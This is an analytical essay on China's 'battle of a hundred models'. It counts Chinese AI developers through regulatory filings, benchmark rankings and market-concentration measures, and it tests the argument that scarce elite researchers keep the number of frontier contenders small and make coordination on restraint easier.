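# China's "battle of a hundred models" as a test of the argument that scarce talent limits the number of AI developers

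## The phrase, the companies and how many of them count as contenders

The "battle of a hundred models" (百模大战, also translated "hundred model war") is the Chinese name for the rush of companies that have released large language models since 2023. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code or work through a task in steps. A handful of companies lead the field in the United States, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. About ten prominent companies in China train such models from scratch, and more than a thousand services have gone through the country's filing procedure for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video.

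The number of Chinese AI developers bears on a common argument in AI policy. According to this argument, only a few researchers can build the most capable models, their scarcity keeps the number of serious developers small, and a small group can agree on restraint more easily than a large one. China seems to have many developers, but how far that weakens the argument depends on which ones are counted, and the available figures range from 1,245 down to one.

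### Basic terms

Developers usually build a model in two stages. They first train a base model from scratch on text, code and often images, which takes most of the computing power. Then they or somebody else adapt it, for example by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions well or knows about a particular trade. A company can therefore sell a chatbot under its own name without having trained a base model.

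Training produces the numbers that make up a model, called its parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access, often through an API. An API lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Developers quote API prices per million tokens and measure a model's usage by the number of tokens it processes.

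The frontier is the level of the most capable models available at a given date. Here, a contender is a developer that trains its own base models and stays within a stated distance of the frontier. The number of contenders depends heavily on the distance chosen, so each count has to be given with its distance.

### How the phrase arose

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity with Chinese users pushed Chinese businesses to release their own models. By March 2023 entrepreneurs were calling this the "hundred model war". Colville's *Hundred Model War*, a dictionary entry for the China Media Project, traces one of the earliest uses of the phrase to the podcast OneMoreAI, on which an unnamed founder said that China had to have a large model of its own. The founder also said that entry was easy, partly because the government regulated AI companies loosely at the time, but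 that hard competition would leave only a few strong models.

State media turned the phrase into a compliment. From 2023, Xinhua and *People's Daily* used it as shorthand for a vigorous national industry, and state television listed it among the year's top ten buzzwords. To a Chinese reader it can recall the Hundred Regiments Offensive of 1940, a campaign against the Japanese army that later accounts made legendary. In October 2023 the newspaper *Global Times* argued that hundreds of models would give the country an AI infrastructure because one industry after another would adopt them.

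The best-known objection came from Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that the war had caused "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power". He granted that foundation models (another name for base models) had let China catch up with the leading edge, but complained that there were now too many of them and too few practical uses. Baidu had its own model and stood to gain from fewer rivals, but Colville, who had no such stake, reached much the same judgement. Many of the models resembled one another and ChatGPT, even in the layout of their web pages, and price cuts had become the main way to stand out. One entrepreneur admitted in 2024 that a company without a model would look inactive.

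### The main developers

The thinning-out that the founder predicted has only partly happened. In *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, a *Caixin Weekly* cover story from the end of 2024, Liu listed six start-ups worth more than a billion dollars each: Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, StepFun and 01.AI. Baichuan and 01.AI concentrated on applications. The other four still release competitive models, as do DeepSeek and five large technology companies.

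- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is an affiliate of a quantitative investment firm. It drew attention at the end of 2024 with V3, an open-weight model that it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models, which Apple is to build into its AI functions for Chinese users.
- Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in April 2023, makes Kimi. The chatbot first became popular because it could handle very long texts.
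- Zhipu AI, or Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in June 2019 and develops the GLM models. In August 2022 it became the first Chinese start-up to release a pre-trained language model of its own.
- MiniMax dates from December 2021, when Yan Junjie left the computer-vision company SenseTime. It is also known for social apps such as Talkie.
- StepFun, whose founder Jiang Daxin was a vice-president at Microsoft, dates from April 2023 and works with the phone makers OPPO and Honor.
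- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs Doubao, the most popular Chinese AI assistant, and Seedance, a video generator.
- Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, develops the Hy models.
- Baidu develops Ernie, and in November 2026 published the weights of a new low-cost model.
- Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, develops the MiMo models. The Flash version of MiMo-V2.6 costs $0.14 per million tokens that it reads.

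In the summer of 2026, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance each released a prominent model within eight weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*. Poe Zhao, an analyst in Beijing, told the newspaper that China now seemed to have a "repeatable system" for producing models close to the frontier. The releases made it harder to treat DeepSeek as the exception and the rest as followers, as an observer could have done until 2025.

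### Services on the government's register

The largest figure cited comes from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under rules in force since August 2023, anyone offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a filing before launch. The regulator publishes running totals of these filings.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
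|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest row comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and those for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June and August totals come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Growth has not slowed, as companies completed 446 filings in all of 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

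The total is not a count of AI developers. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that the figures equal neither the number of models nor the number of firms, and the filing rules explain why. Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") says a company must file if it trains its own model, or if it runs somebody else's open-weight model on its own servers under its own name and nobody has filed that model yet. A company that substantially retrains a filed model may also have to file, though the rules set no threshold for how much retraining counts. Companies that only pass their users' questions to a filed model register an application with the local authorities instead, and the right-hand column of the table shows these registrations.

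Foreign companies also file services with the regulator. In July 2026 the regulator announced seven new services for mobile devices, and the Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* lists Apple and Samsung among the companies behind them, along with Huawei, OPPO and Xiaomi. Apple's service will use Alibaba's Qwen, so more than one filing can rely on the same developer's work.

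The totals in the notices also seem to be inflated by services whose owners have given up. Since April 2026, each total has equalled the previous total plus the new filings, with nothing subtracted.

The register also misses some models. A company that uses a model only internally, or does research without offering the result to the public in mainland China, need not file. That may be why Colville could report more than 300 large language models in China in mid-2024, when the register stood at 188. So the total is not even a safe upper limit. As a measure it tracks how widely Chinese businesses put generative AI in front of the public, and says next to nothing about how many of them could build a leading model. (Filing also gives the government a hold over every provider, which matters for coordination.)

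### Developers of their own models

Beijing is the only city for which the figures separate independently developed models from adapted ones. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026), companies in the capital had 201 models on the national register in January 2026. They had developed 92 of these independently and made the other 109, more than half, by fine-tuning other developers' registered models.

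If the same 46 per cent held for the whole register, about 570 of the 1,245 services would be independently developed. The true figure is probably well below that, because Zhipu, Moonshot, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi all have their headquarters in Beijing, and a city with so many base-model developers should have an unusually high share of independent models. The 92 are also models, not companies, and a large developer can file separate models for text and for images, or for general use and for a single industry. Of Beijing's 201 entries, 80 serve one industry, such as education or security. The city also does not define independent development, so a small model for drafting government documents could qualify as easily as Kimi.

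Government statisticians applied a stricter test in March 2024 and reported that only about 100 Chinese models were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. That standard was generous even then, and the products it refers to are now long out of date. These figures support only a rough conclusion, that Chinese companies have trained dozens of their own language models, possibly a few hundred, and that most of these never come near the frontier.

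### Developers near the frontier

Finding those that do requires a common scale. The usual one is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from all developers and combines the results into one score. In September 2026, on version 4.3 of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, against 45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the news site VentureBeat reported 39 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A cutoff 12 points below the leader would have included one of these four Chinese companies, a cutoff of 15 points three, and a cutoff of 20 points all four.

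On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index, which has harder coding and science tasks and, for the first time, gives most of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but GLM-5.3 fell from 45 to 32. The gap between them doubled from 13 points to 26, although neither developer had released anything new under those names. DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash also scored 32. Only Moonshot, whose new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, remained within 20 points of the top.

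The scores may have dropped because private tests reveal a weakness that public ones had hidden, since public test questions find their way into training data and developers tune their models to well-known tests. Or the new mixture of tests may give more weight to work at which American models are better. Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on expert knowledge and reasoning questions, where Kimi K3.1 Pro answered 37 per cent correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 68 per cent, and on scientific research tasks in a computer terminal, where Kimi scored 34 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63. Yet Kimi came first on another of the nine tests, a set of general terminal tasks. Both explanations are probably partly right, but we cannot tell from the published scores how much each contributes.

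A model's score depends nearly as much on its settings as on the test. Many models can spend more or less computation on a problem before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5, the model that defines the frontier, scores 58 at its highest effort setting. At its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task, it scores 35, below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

ByteDance and Alibaba appear in SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking that tests models on agentic programming, mathematical reasoning, handling very long texts, following instructions exactly and avoiding invented facts. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports the November 2026 results for nineteen models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 73.62. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.46, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 58.95 and GLM-5.3 50.66. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Tencent's Hy4 came next, close together. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro scored 42.06, level with models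 from MiniMax and StepFun, and Xiaomi's two models scored 36.40 and 34.57.

Xiaomi reported in September that MiMo-V2.6-Pro was slightly ahead of GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index. On SuperCLUE, the same model is 16 points behind GLM-5.3 and also behind Xiaomi's own Flash version. People could therefore argue either that Xiaomi is a contender or that it is not, depending on which ranking they chose.

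The table counts the Chinese developers within a given number of points of the leader on each index. The columns show how each count changes with the cut-off, but the counts are not comparable between indices because a point does not measure the same thing on both.

| Distance from the leader | Artificial Analysis v4.3, September (of 4) | Artificial Analysis v5, October (of 3) | SuperCLUE, November (of 9) |
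|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 points | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 points | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 26 points | 4 | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| 33 points | 4 | 3 | 8 |

The top score also rose in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 46, its gap to the leader had grown from 12 points to 19 within weeks. A 15-point rule would then have left Moonshot outside the frontier group too.

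Ratings based on users' votes show a much more crowded field. On the website Arena, people compare the answers of two anonymous models and choose the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall list in the last week of November with 1,527. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th with 1,484. Voters would choose Gemini 4 Carbon over Kimi K3 only about 56 times in 100, because the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating, in this case 39.

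Alibaba's newer Qwen4 Max came ninth in Arena's separate ranking for web page design, and voters would choose the leader over it about 60 times in 100. Two weeks earlier, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for 16 November listed models from Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi and Tencent in the top thirty of that ranking.

Arena's votes measure users' preferences, and on an everyday question a weaker model may satisfy a user just as well as a stronger one. Arena is therefore a fair guide to how many developers can sell a product that people like, but a poor one to which developers could do the hardest research tasks. The votes also suggest that some claims made at launch were too strong. The Los Angeles Times reported in the summer that Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or exceed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By the end of November, voters had placed it 20 points below Fable 5, a small gap but larger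 than the margin of error.

Moonshot is at or near the top of the Chinese field in all of the rankings, and DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba are each in the leading Chinese group in at least two. A strict count therefore gives one Chinese contender, and a reasonable middle count gives four. Counting every large developer with a serious base model of its own gives about ten.

### The lag in months

Analysts often convert a gap in scores into a time lag. They take the best Chinese model's score and measure how much earlier an American model first reached it. The lag is easy to remember and to compare with the pace of the field, but it is fragile, as the Arena ratings show.

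Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. At the end of November its rating was slightly above that of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released at the end of May. By that comparison Moonshot was less than three months behind. But no Chinese model had yet reached the 1,503 rating of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so by this measure the lag was already more than nine months. The two figures come from the same list in the same week, and they differ because Anthropic aimed Opus 4.8 at programming and multi-step reasoning, and voters on general questions liked it less than its predecessor.

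Averaging over many tests and several years would reduce the effect of such accidents, but the estimate would still depend on which tests were chosen, which is why the two versions of the Artificial Analysis index differed. It would also cover only models that outsiders can use. OpenAI has limited its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers, PYMNTS reports, and such models do not appear in public rankings. If American companies hold back more of their strongest models than Chinese companies do, a lag calculated from public models will be too short.

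### The effective number of competitors

All the counts so far give every included company the same weight. Economists who study competition use a measure that takes market share into account, called the effective number of competitors. They square each company's share of the market, add up the squares to get the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and divide one by that index. The result is the number of equally large companies that would give a market the same concentration.

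In an invented example, seven companies have 40, 20, 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5 per cent of a market. The squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and three times 0.0025, which add up to 0.24. One divided by 0.24 gives an effective number of about 4.17 companies, whereas seven equal companies would give exactly 7. If one of the companies with 5 per cent broke up into fifty with 0.1 per cent each, the market would have 56 companies, but the effective number would rise only to 4.21. Hundreds of small services on the government's register can therefore leave the concentration of the market almost unchanged.

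The measure is calculated from shares, so the result also depends on which shares are used. ByteDance has a wide lead in use. In the first half of 2026, Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users and processed over 180 trillion tokens a day, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). China had somewhat more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June, so roughly half of them may use Doubao in a given month. That is not a market share, since many people use several assistants. On SuperCLUE, however, ByteDance's model ranked in the middle of the Chinese models, almost 20 points behind Moonshot's.

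An effective number based on users would therefore give ByteDance a very large weight and Moonshot a small one. That suits questions about prices or profits. It can mislead when the question is whether a few developers could agree on restraint, because a company with hardly any customers can still train a frontier model, and an agreement that left it out would not hold.

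## The talent-scarcity argument, premise by premise

The argument from scarce talent to easier restraint has five premises.

1. Few people can build frontier models.
2. Researchers are the binding input, meaning the input whose shortage sets the limit on output. Chips and money are easier to come by.
3. So only a few contenders can exist.
4. Fewer contenders race less. Racing means accepting more risk, or doing less safety work, in order not to fall behind a rival. Competing on price is a different thing.
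5. Fewer contenders coordinate more easily. Coordination means that several developers keep to a shared limit, such as a pause or a testing standard, that each would be tempted to break alone.

The claims about talent usually come from executives and investors, who make them mostly to explain salaries and valuations. The claims about racing and coordination come from AI governance researchers, who seldom mention talent. A reader can therefore accept one half of the argument and reject the other.

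### How many people can build a frontier model

Public estimates of the talent pool run from about 100 people to hundreds of thousands. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist cites an unnamed technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. The venture capitalist adds that the number has grown since, but that very few people can extend the frontier. *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela*, from the Croatian news site tportal, puts the number able to build the most advanced systems at perhaps a few hundred. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), Naveen Rao, head of AI at the data company Databricks, agreed with his interviewer that fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent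 from the ground up* (2025) gives an unattributed estimate of about 2,000.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has made statements that support each side of the argument. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that he described the industry's hope that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. He then said that the real pool was much bigger than people thought. He guessed that companies could find many thousands of capable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands probably exist.

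None of these figures was published with an explanation of how it was estimated, and the speakers had a stake in the matter. Altman was losing staff to Meta, which he said had offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million, so he had a reason to play down the "shiny names" that rivals were chasing. Rao had sold his own AI start-up to Databricks for $1.3 billion, a price that is easier to justify if people believe such teams are rare.

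Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Rao's figure roughly counts people who could do the job tomorrow, whereas Altman's includes people who could do it if somebody hired them and gave them the means. These groups differ partly in experience. The Brookings article describes staff who run clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, larger than anyone has run before, and only a few companies own such clusters. When there are few laboratories, few people can gain this experience, so the low count of experienced people is partly a result of the small number of laboratories and can't be an independent explanation for it.

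### From few researchers to few contenders

The investment firm Sequoia Capital comes closest to stating that researchers are the binding input. In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, it recalls an earlier view that the cost of computing had left five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A year later, newcomers such as DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence claimed talent as their main advantage, and investors had started to treat computing power as increasingly abundant. Because these investors changed their view of the binding input within a year, that view is a weak basis for predicting how many developers there will be in five years. Zegart and Johnston make a milder argument about China in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), that human capital matters as well as hardware.

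The opposing view is that famous researchers still need outside funding. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists massive computing power, access to data and tolerance for long losses as conditions that favour incumbents. OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that the company began with about twenty former OpenAI employees and raised $2 billion, but that its only product by January 2026 was a tool for fine-tuning models. This is some evidence that talent and $2 billion aren't enough, though a year is a short time to judge by.

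The effects of talent and chips are also hard to separate because chips attract researchers. Mark Zuckerberg, who rebuilt Meta's AI research around a small core team in 2025, told the newsletter Sources that he wanted far more computing power per researcher than any other laboratory had (*I saw Meta's new AI lab*). If the best researchers go where the chips are, the laboratories with the most talent will usually also have the most chips, and a ranking of laboratories can't show which of the two mattered.

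If researchers are nonetheless the limit, the number of contenders is the world's supply of researchers divided by the number each laboratory needs. In The Hans India's *Mark Zuckerberg Calls Meta’s Superintelligence Lab a “Group Science Project”*, Zuckerberg says a laboratory needs 50 to 100 people who can keep the whole project in their heads. The table divides each estimate of the world's supply by those team sizes, taking "a few hundred" as 300 and Altman's "tens of thousands" as 10,000.

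| Estimate of capable people | Teams of 100 | Teams of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 (Brookings) | 1 | 2 |
| A few hundred (tportal) | 3 | 6 |
| Under 1,000 (Rao, in The Verge) | under 10 | under 20 |
| About 2,000 (Fortune) | 20 | 40 |
| Tens of thousands (Altman, in Ma) | 100 or more | 200 or more |

These figures are upper limits, because no market distributes researchers evenly. A rich laboratory might hire more researchers than it needs to keep them away from rivals. This may hurt its own results. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in which adding stars beyond a certain point made results slightly worse. Even as an upper limit, Rao's figure would allow well over the three or four developers people tend to imagine around a negotiating table, so someone can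 believe that frontier researchers are extremely rare and still expect more than a dozen contenders.

The cost of training could also limit the number of AI developers. In an appendix to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect rising training costs to push towards fewer projects, but not necessarily towards one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue equally and still cover their costs. By the same reasoning, revenue of $100 billion and a cost of $20 billion per project would leave room for five, provided that competition between them didn't reduce the revenue. A small number of developers therefore doesn't prove that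 talent is scarce, since training costs could also explain it.

### From few contenders to restraint

Davidson and Hadshar also state the claim about racing. Several projects each have a reason to develop capabilities before the others do, and the pressure could be strong enough to make them neglect safety. Merging the western projects into one would remove their reason to race each other. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a similar result with a formal model in which extra teams can raise the danger of an AI disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that, under its assumptions, each laboratory races harder when there are more of them.

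But Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the effect is large. Teams inside a single project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. Rivalry can also encourage safety, because competitors examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products where customers can tell the difference. They tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Their work therefore supports the claim that fewer projects race less, but not the conclusions others draw from it.

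They also compare one project with several, whereas the question in China's case is whether ten developers race harder than four. Merging every project into one eliminates rivalry, but if ten developers become four, each still has three rivals. If each developer watches mainly the one just ahead or just behind, two developers are enough to create most of the pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a two-player race and traced unsafe choices to a player's position in the race.

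The case that fewer developers can coordinate more easily is partly arithmetic. A shared limit works only if every important developer accepts it and keeps to it. If each has a 90 per cent chance of complying, and the chances are independent, three developers all comply 73 per cent of the time and ten all comply 35 per cent of the time. The figures illustrate only that full compliance becomes less likely as developers are added, because real developers watch each other and one government may have power over them all. Forethought supports the claim indirectly, arguing that racing makes it harder to pause at a dangerous moment and that a government, with its limited attention, can work more closely with fewer projects. Gan supports it more directly with a model in which one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every laboratory.

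Small numbers don't guarantee agreement, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model with only two firms. When they are evenly matched, both pause while their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle, but race beyond that point. Willingness matters as well, and ten developers who share a fear might find it easier to agree on limits than two who don't. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, and that Chinese authorities, the US president and the chief executive of Nvidia dismissed their fears. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders proposed at the end of November that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become.

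### The converse claim

People who look at China often make the reverse argument, starting from abundant talent. China's universities, laboratories and firms train many AI researchers without sending them abroad. This supply of talent increases the number of developers, which intensifies competition and makes coordination more difficult.

The original argument holds that if elite researchers are scarce, there will be few contenders. The claim about China is the inverse, that if researchers are plentiful, there will be many contenders, and it doesn't follow from the original. A country with five pilots can't run fifty airlines, but a country with 50,000 pilots may still have only three airlines because aircraft are expensive.

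A simple formula shows what is missing. Let R be the number of elite researchers in a country, C the number of chips and M the money available, and let r, c and m be the amounts that one contender needs. The largest possible number of contenders is

N = min(R/r, C/c, M/m).

When R/r is the smallest of the three terms, researchers are the binding input, and training more of them makes room for more contenders until another term becomes the smallest. The converse therefore also assumes that researchers remain the binding input after the pool has grown. Even then, the formula gives only the number of contenders there is room for, and the actual number also depends on how many want to enter.

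The original claim implies that if there are many contenders, elite researchers are not scarce. So if China has many contenders and few elite researchers, the claim is wrong. If it has plenty of both, the claim survives, but the converse still needs evidence that the supply of researchers led to the large number of contenders. To tell these cases apart, we need a measure of elite researchers that doesn't depend on their employers' success, because counting everyone at a leading laboratory as elite would assume the answer.

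The claims about racing and coordination, by contrast, are comparisons. If a fall from ten contenders to four reduces racing, a rise from four to ten increases it, unless the order of events matters. The gap in logic is therefore between talent and the number of contenders. The later claims could still be false, but reversing the argument doesn't weaken them.

### Three meanings of talent supply

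"China has a lot of AI talent" can mean that it has many competent researchers, many elite ones, or researchers who can easily change employers. Each would affect the number of contenders differently.

Competent researchers can train a model by known methods, keep the computing system running and adapt published work. Rao said the pool of people who build and manage infrastructure was growing, while finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James". A large pool of competent people lets many companies follow the frontier at some distance. Those companies could fill the government's register with services, and perhaps train dozens of models independently, without adding one contender under a strict cut-off.

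An elite researcher is one of the few people whose presence measurably changes what a laboratory can build. Rao's example was a programmer, by then at OpenAI, whose code for running models on chips had, Rao estimated, saved about $4 billion. A country can have many competent researchers and very few elite ones. More graduates probably mean more elite researchers eventually, but nobody knows the ratio, and it may depend on who gets to work with large clusters.

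Researchers who are free to change employers can spread out over more companies or gather in a few, so mobility has no fixed effect on the number of AI developers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which added two laboratories without increasing the world's supply of researchers. Meta, however, built its core team by recruiting from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Thinking Machines Lab lost one co-founder to Meta and two senior people to OpenAI within about a year of its founding. Mobility tends to raise the number of developers when investors will fund people who leave, and to lower it when one or two employers can outbid the rest.

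### Two imagined countries

Suppose a contender needs 100 elite researchers and 50,000 chips, and money is no obstacle. A researcher-rich country has 2,000 elite researchers and 200,000 chips. A chip-rich country has 300 elite researchers and two million chips.

| | Researcher-rich country | Chip-rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Contenders that researchers allow | 20 | 3 |
| Contenders that chips allow | 4 | 40 |
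| Largest possible number | 4 | 3 |
| After doubling the researchers | 4 | 6 |
| After doubling the chips | 8 | 3 |

The two countries could have almost the same number of contenders for opposite reasons, so we can't tell from the number alone whether chips or researchers are the limit. Pay would be a better sign. Employers in the chip-rich country would offer researchers enormous sums, much as Meta did, while the researcher-rich country would have 1,600 elite researchers with nowhere to do frontier work at home, some of whom would emigrate while others built applications. Adding 50,000 competent researchers would not change the number of contenders in either country.

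The movement of researchers would matter in both countries. In the researcher-rich country, founders might divide the chips among eight laboratories with 25,000 each. None would have enough chips to reach the frontier, but all eight might stay close behind it, and a generous cut-off would include them all. In the chip-rich country, three laboratories could split into six if Zuckerberg's lower figure of 50 people were enough for a team.

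The formula is too rigid in one respect, because skill can partly replace chips. ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI* lists data, GPUs (the chips used for training) and talented people as the ingredients of a frontier model, calls China "GPU-poor", and discusses algorithmic innovations that could shift the balance towards those with fewer chips. If spare researchers in the researcher-rich country found a way to halve the chips each contender needs, the country's limit would rise from four contenders to eight. That's probably the best case for the converse in a country short of chips. But the discovery would have to spread, because a laboratory that kept the method to itself would gain a lead and no new contenders would join it.

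### What the premises predict for China

By late 2026 it is obvious that China has many AI developers, so predicting this would not test the argument. The useful predictions are about why there are so many and what changes with their number.

| Premise | What it predicts for China | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can build frontier models | The same few people lead or found the best laboratories, and a laboratory that loses several of them falls back | Teams of recent graduates reach the frontier without experienced leaders, or major departures leave later models no weaker |
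| Researchers are the binding input | Laboratories with stronger teams lead even when they have fewer chips | Results follow chips or money, or a laboratory advances sharply after getting more chips for the same staff |
| Few contenders can exist | New contenders form around elite researchers who leave older ones, and the older ones suffer | Many contenders stay near the frontier although elite researchers are few |
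| Fewer contenders race less | Testing before release shrinks as the field fills, and recovers when companies leave it | Safety work holds steady or grows while the number of contenders rises |
| Fewer contenders coordinate more easily | Shared limits fail more often in China than among the smaller group of American leaders, and hold better as the field thins | A crowded Chinese field keeps to a common limit, or a handful of American companies can't |

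If the talent pipeline produced the many contenders, as the converse claims, the supply of elite researchers should have grown before the number of contenders did, and companies close to that supply should have entered first. If the contenders instead appeared within months of ChatGPT's release and drew on researchers who had been in the talent pool for years, that would suggest that the pool made their entry possible but something else triggered it.

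The table leaves out price cuts because a company can sell below cost and still test its models thoroughly. The prediction about the number of contenders is weaker than it looks. If a third of Rao's 1,000 people worked in China, they could staff three to six core teams of Zuckerberg's size. The middle count of four Chinese contenders falls within that range, so it is consistent with the view that frontier researchers are very rare. About ten contenders would need 500 to 1,000 people, at least half the world's supply by Rao's figure.

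### What one country can show

Nobody can observe what China's AI field would have looked like with the same market and government but few researchers. Other countries are imperfect comparisons. The United States has many researchers too and fewer leading developers, but it also differs from China in its investors, chips and laws.

Several possible causes also changed together. After 2022, demand for chatbots jumped, developers published stronger open-weight models, investors moved money into the field, and access to advanced chips changed. If the number of contenders grew in the same years as the number of researchers, each of these changes could have contributed. Later evidence can weaken the case for some of them, for example if companies kept entering after investment had fallen, but a few years of history aren't enough to determine how much each one contributed.

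The evidence also comes from companies that had already succeeded. *Caixin*'s list of six start-ups contained only companies already worth more than a billion dollars, and Zegart and Johnston examined DeepSeek's staff after its models had become famous. If 80 of 100 start-ups had elite founders, and one in ten succeeded whether or not its founders were elite, eight of the ten successful start-ups would have elite founders. An observer who studied only those ten might conclude that elite founders bring success, although they made no difference. The observer would also need evidence about the other 90, but few people write about start-ups that don't succeed.

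Evidence from one country can still disprove the claim that scarce talent always keeps the field small. It would do so if ten developers stayed near the frontier in China even though elite researchers were demonstrably scarce there. But one country's experience can't show how much the number of contenders usually changes when the supply of researchers grows. Comparisons within China help a little, such as between companies that lost their leading researchers and companies that kept them, or between the years before and after Baichuan and 01.AI turned to applications. These comparisons aren't independent, though, because the companies hire from one another and build on one another's published models.

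## How deep China's pool of AI researchers is

China has a great many AI researchers by every available count. It's much harder to establish how many are elite, because the counts rely on published papers, and a name on a paper is weak evidence of that person's importance to a laboratory. DeepSeek is the best-documented company because its technical papers list the people who worked on each model.

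### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, an open catalogue that links publications to authors and institutions, and listed that person's affiliations by date. Someone who published from Peking University, then Stanford, then Peking University again would appear as a researcher who went to the United States and came back. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of the 223 people and affiliations for 201.

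In June 2026, the same two researchers repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. By then DeepSeek had published papers on two more models, V3.2 and V4. Both studies identify a "Key Team" of 31 people whose names appear on every paper.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
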